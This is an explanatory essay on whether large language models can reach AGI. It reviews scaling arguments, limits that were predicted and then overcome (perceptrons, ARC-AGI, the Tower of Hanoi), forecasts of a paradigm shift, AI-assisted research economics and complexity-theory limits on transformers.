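Dario Amodei relies more on the field's track record than on a list of gaps. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled that critics first said models could learn grammar but not meaning. Later they said models could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph, and later still that developers would run out of data or that models couldn't reason. Each time, he said, researchers either found a way around the problem or discovered that scaling overcame it.

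Amodei's explanation goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017 and described to Patel in February 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. According to the hypothesis, clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients: the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps producing gains as training grows, and techniques that keep the calculation numerically stable.

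Amodei's main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things that nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks the same thing is now happening with reinforcement learning, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

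This hypothesis is hard to refute. It allows for a new training objective, so when text prediction alone proved insufficient and developers added reinforcement learning, Amodei could count the result as a confirmation. Khoja and Hiscott count the same addition as a breakthrough. If the hypothesis only means that the winning method will benefit from more compute, many sceptics, including Sutton, would agree with it.

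He also told Patel that he didn't know for sure whether models need continual learning, but that training plus what a model learns from its context window "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He argued that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, so a model that reads a whole code base quickly picks up what a new employee needs months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code base already records most of what a worker needs to know. Patel's own video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, much of which isn't written down.

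Amodei and Khoja could therefore both be right about the technology and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A model with no lasting memory might do an enormous amount of economically valuable work, but it could not score above 90% on the ten-ability test. Amodei runs a company that sells such models, which is a reason to trust the record of predicted limits more than his summary of it.

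### Predicted limits and what happened to them

Some of those predictions came with a proof or a test. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Papert proved limits on the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. The simplest example is "exclusive or", a function that should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. More data or more training can't change this.

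Minsky and Papert's proof of the perceptron's limit still holds. They knew that extra layers could remove the limit, but they wrongly judged, intuitively, that extending the perceptron in this way would prove "sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers to learn useful features, and modern deep learning grew out of such networks.

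LeCun made a much less formal prediction in 2022. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text in the world explains this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered a question about this correctly. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he assumed. This was only one question, though, and the IntPhys 2 results of 2025 suggest that a model can describe such events in words long before it can judge them in a video.

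The same year, Scott Alexander argued with Marcus about whether larger models would fix the mistakes Marcus kept finding in smaller ones. They were closer than their tone suggested, because both thought AI probably needs a paradigm shift. Alexander put the chance at 60%, and Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put it at 90%. They disagreed more about what the shift would involve. Marcus gave an 80% chance that AI would need to manipulate symbols, and Alexander gave 34%. Alexander proposed five bets, and Marcus accepted the two about a paradigm shift.

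Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was only a larger version of GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Nobody has run this test, because developers have added training on human ratings, reinforcement learning and tools as well as making models larger.

People may never even agree on what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus wrote that he would count the use of LLMs as a single component of a larger system, for example one with a memory for symbolic statements that it could read and write, if the field adopted that approach. A modern agent that keeps notes in files and runs code is at least close to that. Khoja and Hiscott would call most of these changes ordinary engineering.

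Another prediction in that exchange was tested sooner. Marcus quoted the conclusion of BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors, which said that some tasks would require "new approaches, rather than scale alone". A few months later, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues took 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. When they prompted OpenAI's Codex model to write out its reasoning before answering, it beat the average rater on 17 of them. Scale alone was not enough, as the BIG-bench paper said, but the new approach was a change in prompting.

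Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) claimed to find a limit in reasoning models themselves. It tested them on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Above a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, and giving them the correct procedure barely helped. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

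Critics, starting with Alex Lawsen, found problems with Apple's experiment. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out within their output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the Hanoi moves, models could write one.

These criticisms explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but some models failed at around eight to ten disks, where the solutions take 255 to 1,023 moves and would have fitted within the output limits. A small error rate could account for much of this. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would fail about 64% of ten-disk puzzles. Such failures show a weakness in following long procedures, but they aren't good evidence that the model can't reason. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used an LLM to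 solve a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Their software broke the puzzle into single moves and chose each one by a vote among repeated runs of the LLM.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to resist scaling, so they are a cleaner test than most. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version, from 2019, and GPT-4o, which came out four years after GPT-3, scored about 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of compute. The second version of the puzzles, from March 2025, was harder. The o3 model that OpenAI released to customers scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

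The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and then achieve it. Human testers solved all 135 games without any preparation, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level compares how many actions the model took with how many a person took:

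score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The model is compared with the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1% for the level despite solving it. A model that solved every level with 26% more actions than the player would score about 63%.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves.

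| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the other set-up for Astra also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. On a like-for-like basis, the score therefore rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in about six months. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

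A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, the model solved all six levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and weren't built for the test. Software written for a particular game doesn't meet the second condition. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

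These scores may overstate general ability. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less. On a game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

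The record is also weaker evidence about architectures than it looks, because nobody outside the companies can say how much of the progress in 2026 came from the transformer rather than something new. But the results count against any claim that the industry's general approach would fail at unfamiliar puzzles. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called a score of 7.8% "terribly low" for games that people find easy, and Astra scored eight times as much that September.

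### Limits that have held

Some predicted limits remain. In 2021 Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, argued that GPT-3's lack of an external memory was a basic shortcoming. Four years later GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage. Developers have since attached notes and search tools to their models, but Kurenkov's objection still holds for the network itself.

Marcus predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still invent facts, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 did. Anthropic's models invented facts much less often in 2025, almost as rarely as people do, so this limit has weakened and may not last.

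AI's abilities also remain uneven in ways few people would have predicted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that AI can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd thinks some of these gaps come from a lack of basic skill, not just from missing software around the model.

Collections of failed predictions probably make the sceptics look worse than they deserve, because the predictions with clear outcomes are mostly narrow. Someone can disprove a claim about one question or puzzle in an afternoon. Testing the claim that models can't learn a job over six months, as a person does, takes at least six months, and few people have tried. Broader claims like this one matter more for AGI and are still unresolved.

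### Did scaling bring the limits down?

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this record and still deny that it supports scaling, because developers overcame many of the limits only after changing something other than scale. Multilayer networks needed backpropagation. Models succeeded on the BIG-bench tasks with a new kind of prompt, and on the 20-disk puzzle with software that split it into steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose almost fivefold when OpenAI changed what the model could remember, without changing the model itself. Chollet wrote in 2024 that nobody could have got o3's result by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

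GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but it did not have the new training in reasoning. On the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, OpenAI reported scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 36.7% for GPT-4.5 and 87.3% for o3-mini, a much smaller model that did have this training. Scale helped a good deal, but the new training helped far more. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

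Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said he would bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as an admission that AGI depends on such an architecture. Altman's remark doesn't imply that, since a better architecture could exist without being necessary for AGI.

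The sceptics' answer refutes the claim that bigger versions of GPT-3 would have been enough. It is weaker against Khoja and Hiscott, who expect new ideas and claim only that the remaining ones are modest. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, chain-of-thought prompts, reinforcement learning and better memory settings all left the basic architecture in place. But if overcoming each important limit took a new idea, the date of AGI depends partly on when people have the next one.

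## The case that a new paradigm would come soon

People who think LLMs can't become AGI often conclude that AGI is too distant to worry about. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. He argues that the wait depends on how different the successor must be from today's models and how fast developers could build it once somebody had the idea.

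### A successor with familiar ancestors

Alexander pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree. Claude shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot, and only a very distant one with everything else descended from the multilayer networks of the 1960s. He asks where on this tree a new paradigm would branch off, if AGI needs one. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning. Even the designs that LeCun and Marcus prefer would inherit a good deal from deep learning.

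Alexander uses the spacing of past advances to estimate a 25% chance of a new paradigm as important as the LLM within three years, and a 25% chance of one as important as deep learning within five years. He points out that people who expect LLMs alone to become AGI think that will take about as long.

A one-in-four chance is too high to ignore, but it leaves a three-in-four chance of a longer wait. The family tree gives little reason to expect a shorter one, because it indicates how much of today's technology a successor could reuse but very little about how long the missing part will take to find. Researchers had shown by 1986 that backpropagation could train multilayer networks, but deep learning didn't take over the field for another quarter of a century. For much of that time, they lacked the data and compute to show what such networks could do. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would not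 face that delay.

### The compute is already there

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they won't have to do it again. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

That assumes the new design runs well on the chips the laboratories own. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even when a rival is better in principle. A design that needs many small steps in sequence, as the LSTM did, would run slowly on graphics processors and might look like a failure in the early tests that laboratories use to decide whether to invest more.

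A new paradigm may be limited by how quickly it can collect data, rather than by compute. Sutton's agents would learn from the results of their own actions, and a robot or a business can't produce ten years of results in a week. Simulation would help where good simulators exist. Alexander's premise is most convincing for a successor that trains on existing data and chips, but that kind of successor would also differ least from an LLM.

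### Proposals in reserve

Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how often breakthroughs arrive. He says that in the past, new paradigms proved useful once the old one stopped improving with scale. LLMs still improve with scale, so the leading labs have little reason to risk an alternative. If scaling stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the labs try the proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from where it left off. He concludes that the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from LLMs, whether or not LLMs reach AGI.

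LeCun's, Chollet's and Sutskever's companies are all working on proposals for a new paradigm. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave a commercial reason why the large developers might not use continual learning even if they had a workable method. Each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and would have to start teaching it again whenever the developer released a better one, which now happens every few months.

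But predicting a successor within a few months is much bolder than giving it a 25% chance in three to five years. Alexander's conclusion about extrapolation depends on the bolder claim, because the trend would break if the successor took nine years to find. The only support for the shorter estimate is that proposals exist, as many did for AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and nobody knows whether any of the current ones works at scale.

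### How much Hassabis thinks is missing

Demis Hassabis gives roughly even odds that a big idea or two is still missing. In January 2026 he said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and that he also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window (Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). A month later he added long-term planning and consistency to this list, and said he expected AGI in five to eight years (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

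By June he was predicting AGI in three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three, according to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Between February and October he brought the expected date forward by roughly two to four years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he saw difficult but not insurmountable problems in the way of building it.

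澎湃新闻 links the new forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. Better predictions of how drugs bind to proteins have little bearing on whether a model can learn continually. The account also gives no new count of missing breakthroughs. Hassabis knows what DeepMind is developing, so his confidence may reflect unpublished results, but he also has a commercial interest in the forecast.

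### From obscurity to great power

Steven Byrnes also expects a new paradigm, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he says AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away and stresses how unsure he is. He guesses that once the new approach does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years.

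Byrnes bases this on the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out almost random. The plan for it has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which resemble anything they did on the savannah. A person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets better at it within hours, without an engineering project to prepare them. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and that an AI with it could learn each new job the same way.

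He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train such a system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute that LLMs used in 2022. If so, Hooker's obstacle would matter much less, since even a chip badly suited to the system could train it, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to build such a system.

One objection is that somebody would already have found an idea this valuable. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large potential profit, but he points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented years earlier. The Riemann Hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, remains unproven despite a long-standing $1 million prize, yet its eventual proof may turn out to be elegant.

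These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, which does little to support the case that this one will arrive soon. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that simulations based on them have no practical use.

His claim about the speed of what follows is also uncertain, because most technologies start out poor and improve in public view. Learning systems could be an exception. A reader on Astral Codex Ten imagined an agent that learned continually but 100 times more slowly than a person. A colleague would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, so no employer would want it. Such a system could improve a lot and still look useless until shortly before it became very useful. Researchers measuring its learning speed would have some warning that people watching only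 for useful products would miss.

Byrnes's view also undermines Alexander's advice to extrapolate from LLMs. Alexander assumes the next paradigm will start where LLMs stop and progress at the same rate. But Byrnes expects it to start with toy models far weaker than the LLMs of the time, then overtake those LLMs within months or a few years. Forecasters could not see this coming from the trend in LLM performance.

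### More researchers and harder ideas

Alexander's estimate assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at least as often as before, but researchers may already have made the easy discoveries. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they age, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that the number of researchers has grown faster in AI than in any earlier science.

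The best-known evidence on this comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the pace of progress in a field with the research effort behind it:

research productivity = rate of progress / number of researchers

To compare fields, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Computer chips are a clear example because the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years while the number of researchers grew. Keeping up that pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, according to the summary in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind. Each researcher therefore contributes about one-eighteenth as much. Bloom and his co-authors also found declines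 in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

Both sides can use this result. Ideas became harder to find, but chips kept improving on schedule because the industry kept adding researchers. That steady improvement is enough for Alexander's argument, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard economic model of this process to AI:

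Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the compute to reach the same performance. Ȧ is the amount by which it improves in a given period, L is the number of researchers, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless L rises too. A fixed number of researchers would make ever slower progress.

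So far L has risen very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates a company's staff grows 18-fold in roughly three to four years, an increase that took the chip industry about four decades. Over the same period, algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year. This supports Alexander's argument for as long as hiring continues at this pace, but that can't be very long, because a company with 5,000 employees that tripled in size every year would have more than 1.2 million after five years.

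Neither set of numbers measures paradigm shifts, though. Chipmakers were improving a known technology. Gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many small changes, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and much less from a few advances like the transformer. If nearly all additional researchers work on the present paradigm, they could sustain those small gains without making a new one more likely. Alexander says the leading laboratories avoid risky alternatives while scaling works, so he can't count all their staff as searching for a successor.

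### AI systems as researchers

AI could supply the additional effort when hiring slows. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

If such systems become as capable as human researchers, the 18-fold increase in researchers that chipmaking needed looks small. Genewein and colleagues note that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking compute from other work. They estimate that effective compute, which combines more and better hardware with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same money would buy 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months.

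More researchers would still have to wait for experimental results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. Testing a new architecture takes a relatively large amount of compute, because a design that wins at small scale may lose at large scale. A better model also can't help with research until developers have trained and deployed it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay together with the growing difficulty of further progress, and allows for part of the potential gain to be lost.

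Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. The last number is how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rises as algorithms improve. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The unknown is r, the proportional increase in research productivity from each additional point, and it has to exceed about 15%.

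Cunningham and colleagues made a rough measurement by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Estimates of how much AI helped programmers at the start of that period were not clearly above zero. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

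They also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. A shortfall today doesn't refute Alexander's estimate either, because the estimate only requires breakthroughs to keep their past pace. Feedback too weak to sustain acceleration by itself still adds to whatever growth in people and compute is happening anyway.

The kind of research that AI speeds up is a bigger problem for him. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as when a program has to run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as with new architectures. They find it plausible that AI systems will make good progress on measurable targets but remain less effective at major breakthroughs, such as a method that lets models learn efficiently in new environments. As evidence on the other side, they cite Anthropic's comparison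 of decisions made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing the next step in a project is a narrower task than choosing a new direction for the field, but the result suggests that AI's judgement is improving along with its programming skill.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the doubt by imagining a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with the content restricted to science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. If they are right, AI systems may be much better at combining existing concepts than at forming new ones.

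A new AI paradigm might not need new concepts of that depth. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks before Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around it in 2017. An AI system that tested thousands of combinations of known parts could plausibly have found that design. It would be less likely to find the paradigm Byrnes has in mind. He expects LLMs to help the search only about as much as earlier research tools did.

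### Whether anyone can date a paradigm shift

Genewein and colleagues are much less willing than Alexander to put numbers on the next paradigm. They see fairly broad agreement that LLMs, as trained and equipped today, are not enough for AGI, but they divide the missing pieces into evolutions of the present approach and true paradigm shifts.

Continual learning, better working memory and nearly unlimited context count as evolutions, because large groups of researchers are already working on them with the best current models. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. The report calls predicting these changes and their effects "near impossible", and mainly discusses evolutions instead.

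This division removes some of the apparent conflict with Hassabis, whose company employs the report's main authors. Nearly everything he lists as missing would count as an evolution, so he can expect AGI in two to three years without claiming to know when a paradigm shift will come. Khoja and Hiscott likewise put continual learning in their middle category. Byrnes, unlike all of them, counts it as a paradigm shift. If he is right, its date is as hard to predict as any other paradigm shift's.

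Alexander could reply that he can estimate from past frequency without knowing what the next idea will be, just as an insurer can price fire insurance for a town without knowing whose house will burn. But his estimate would rest on only a handful of paradigm shifts in AI, whereas the insurer has data on thousands of similar houses.

The past intervals between breakthroughs may also be a poor basis for predicting the next one. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come mostly in response to the existing approach reaching its ceiling, and Alexander says much the same about the laboratories. In that case, the date of the next shift depends on when LLMs stop improving and how long a determined search then takes. The nine years since the transformer are a poor guide to the length of such a search, because for many of those years the largest developers had little reason to look for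 a replacement. The search might take months if one of the existing proposals works, or decades if the answer is as hard to find as the algorithm of the cortex has been.

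## What has been proved about the limits of transformers

Theorists have proved several limits on what transformers can compute, and sceptics sometimes cite them as proof that AGI needs another architecture. Most of these theorems concern what a network could do with the best possible weights, which training may fail to find. A limit that appears only on extremely long inputs may also never matter in practice.

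### One pass through a fixed number of layers

The best-known limit applies to transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by circuits of simple gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed threshold. The gates are arranged in levels, and each level works on the results of earlier ones. A problem is in TC⁰ if these circuits can solve it at every input length with the same number of levels. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Such circuits are good at work that splits into independent parts. For instance, they can add up a million numbers, because a gate can take any number of inputs at once.

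A transformer fits this description because its number of layers is fixed. The hardest operation within a layer is the averaging in attention, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of levels. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a typical proof builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and joins them. The resulting circuit for an 80-layer network has the same depth whether the text has a hundred words or a million.

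Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits in each number inside the network grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Real chips use 16 or 32 bits at any length, which is more restrictive on very long inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that if the number of bits stays fixed, the network's power falls to a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits cannot compute whether most of their inputs are on. In *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), David Chiang showed that Merrill and Sabharwal's limit still holds at levels of precision far beyond practical use.

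### Following five cups

Suppose a magician lines up five cups, A to E, and repeatedly swaps neighbouring cups. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups gives BACDE, then swapping the second and third gives BCADE, and then swapping the third and fourth gives BCDAE. The task is to read a list of swaps and give the final order. You can do this by keeping track of the current order, but that takes one step per swap, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

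A transformer can save time by combining swaps in parallel. One layer could work out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2 while doing the same for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The next layer could combine those results into groups of four. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list of swaps.

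A shortcut of fixed depth would avoid the problem. With two cups, counting the swaps is enough, because the order has reversed if the total is odd. Three cups also have a shortcut, but nobody has found one for five. A theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s suggests why. He showed how to translate every problem in a class called NC¹ into a series of rearrangements of five objects. Circuits for NC¹ use two-input gates and can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. A shortcut for five cups would therefore be a shortcut for everything in NC¹.

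Most complexity theorists believe that no such shortcut exists, a conjecture written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Nobody has proved it, or even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the input length. So the claim that a transformer can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series in one pass depends on this conjecture, unlike Minsky and Papert's proof about the perceptron.

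Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all positions at once, which makes it fast enough to train on a huge scale but also makes it shallow. An LSTM, which processes positions in sequence, suits the cup problem much better but is slow to train. They suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, the theorem supports doubts about scaling but gives no reason to prefer a replacement that is equally parallel.

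The theorem applies only to exact answers on long enough inputs. It doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output, as every LLM does when it writes more than one word.

### Practical lengths and trained networks

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, later calculated how much depth a transformer needs for an input of a given length. Their result covers any process that moves between a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups. A transformer with 32 layers, like a small Llama 3.1 model, can follow such a process without error for 107 steps, and one with 80 layers can follow it for about 440,000. By these figures, doubling the number of steps requires four more layers, so a million steps would take about 85. Widening the layers instead works poorly, because under the usual conjectures the width would have to grow faster than any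 fixed power of the input length.

Suitable weights are guaranteed to exist for these numbers, and better weights might do better still. The theorem therefore probably doesn't constrain a deep model much on tasks like this one.

Training also has to find the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal report that the depth at which training succeeded in their experiments closely matched the theory. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied networks trained on versions of the cup problem. They replaced some of a network's internal numbers with numbers from a run on a slightly different series and checked whether the answer changed.

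They found no sign that the networks followed the rearrangements one by one. Some networks learned to combine them in growing groups, as described above. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 orders, and then used grouping to settle the rest. The method a network learned depended largely on chance and sometimes made a big difference to accuracy on long series, so two networks with the same architecture can differ in how far they can follow the cups.

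*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) connects the theorem to a practical failure. Liu and Lee gave models 12-second videos in which three identical cups or cards changed places five times. Every existing model they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. The theorem can't explain this result, because it requires at least five objects and a long series of swaps. The likely cause is poor perception of motion, since the models did badly after even a single swap and Gemini described swaps that had never happened. When Liu and Lee fine-tuned a model to write out the objects' paths before answering, it scored above 90%.

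### What writing out the steps adds

A model that writes down the order of the five cups after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. It finds the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list, then applies the swap to that order. This takes the same number of layers for the millionth swap as for the first.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power depends on the number of intermediate steps it may write for an input of length n. The table combines these results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

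| Steps written | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which include two cups but not five if the conjecture is true |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, including five cups, but nothing that takes a computer much more than n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
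| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

For a list of 1,000 swaps, log n is about 10 and n is 1,000, so the number of written steps matters a great deal. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that theorists usually regard as efficiently solvable. But for an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps is a million, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably infeasible. Their constructions also idealise attention by dividing it equally among the best matches and giving none to the rest.

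Theorists prove the last row of the table by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A system that can imitate every such machine is called Turing complete. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log of every move. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the head's position, looks back through the log for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention is enough, given unlimited steps and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

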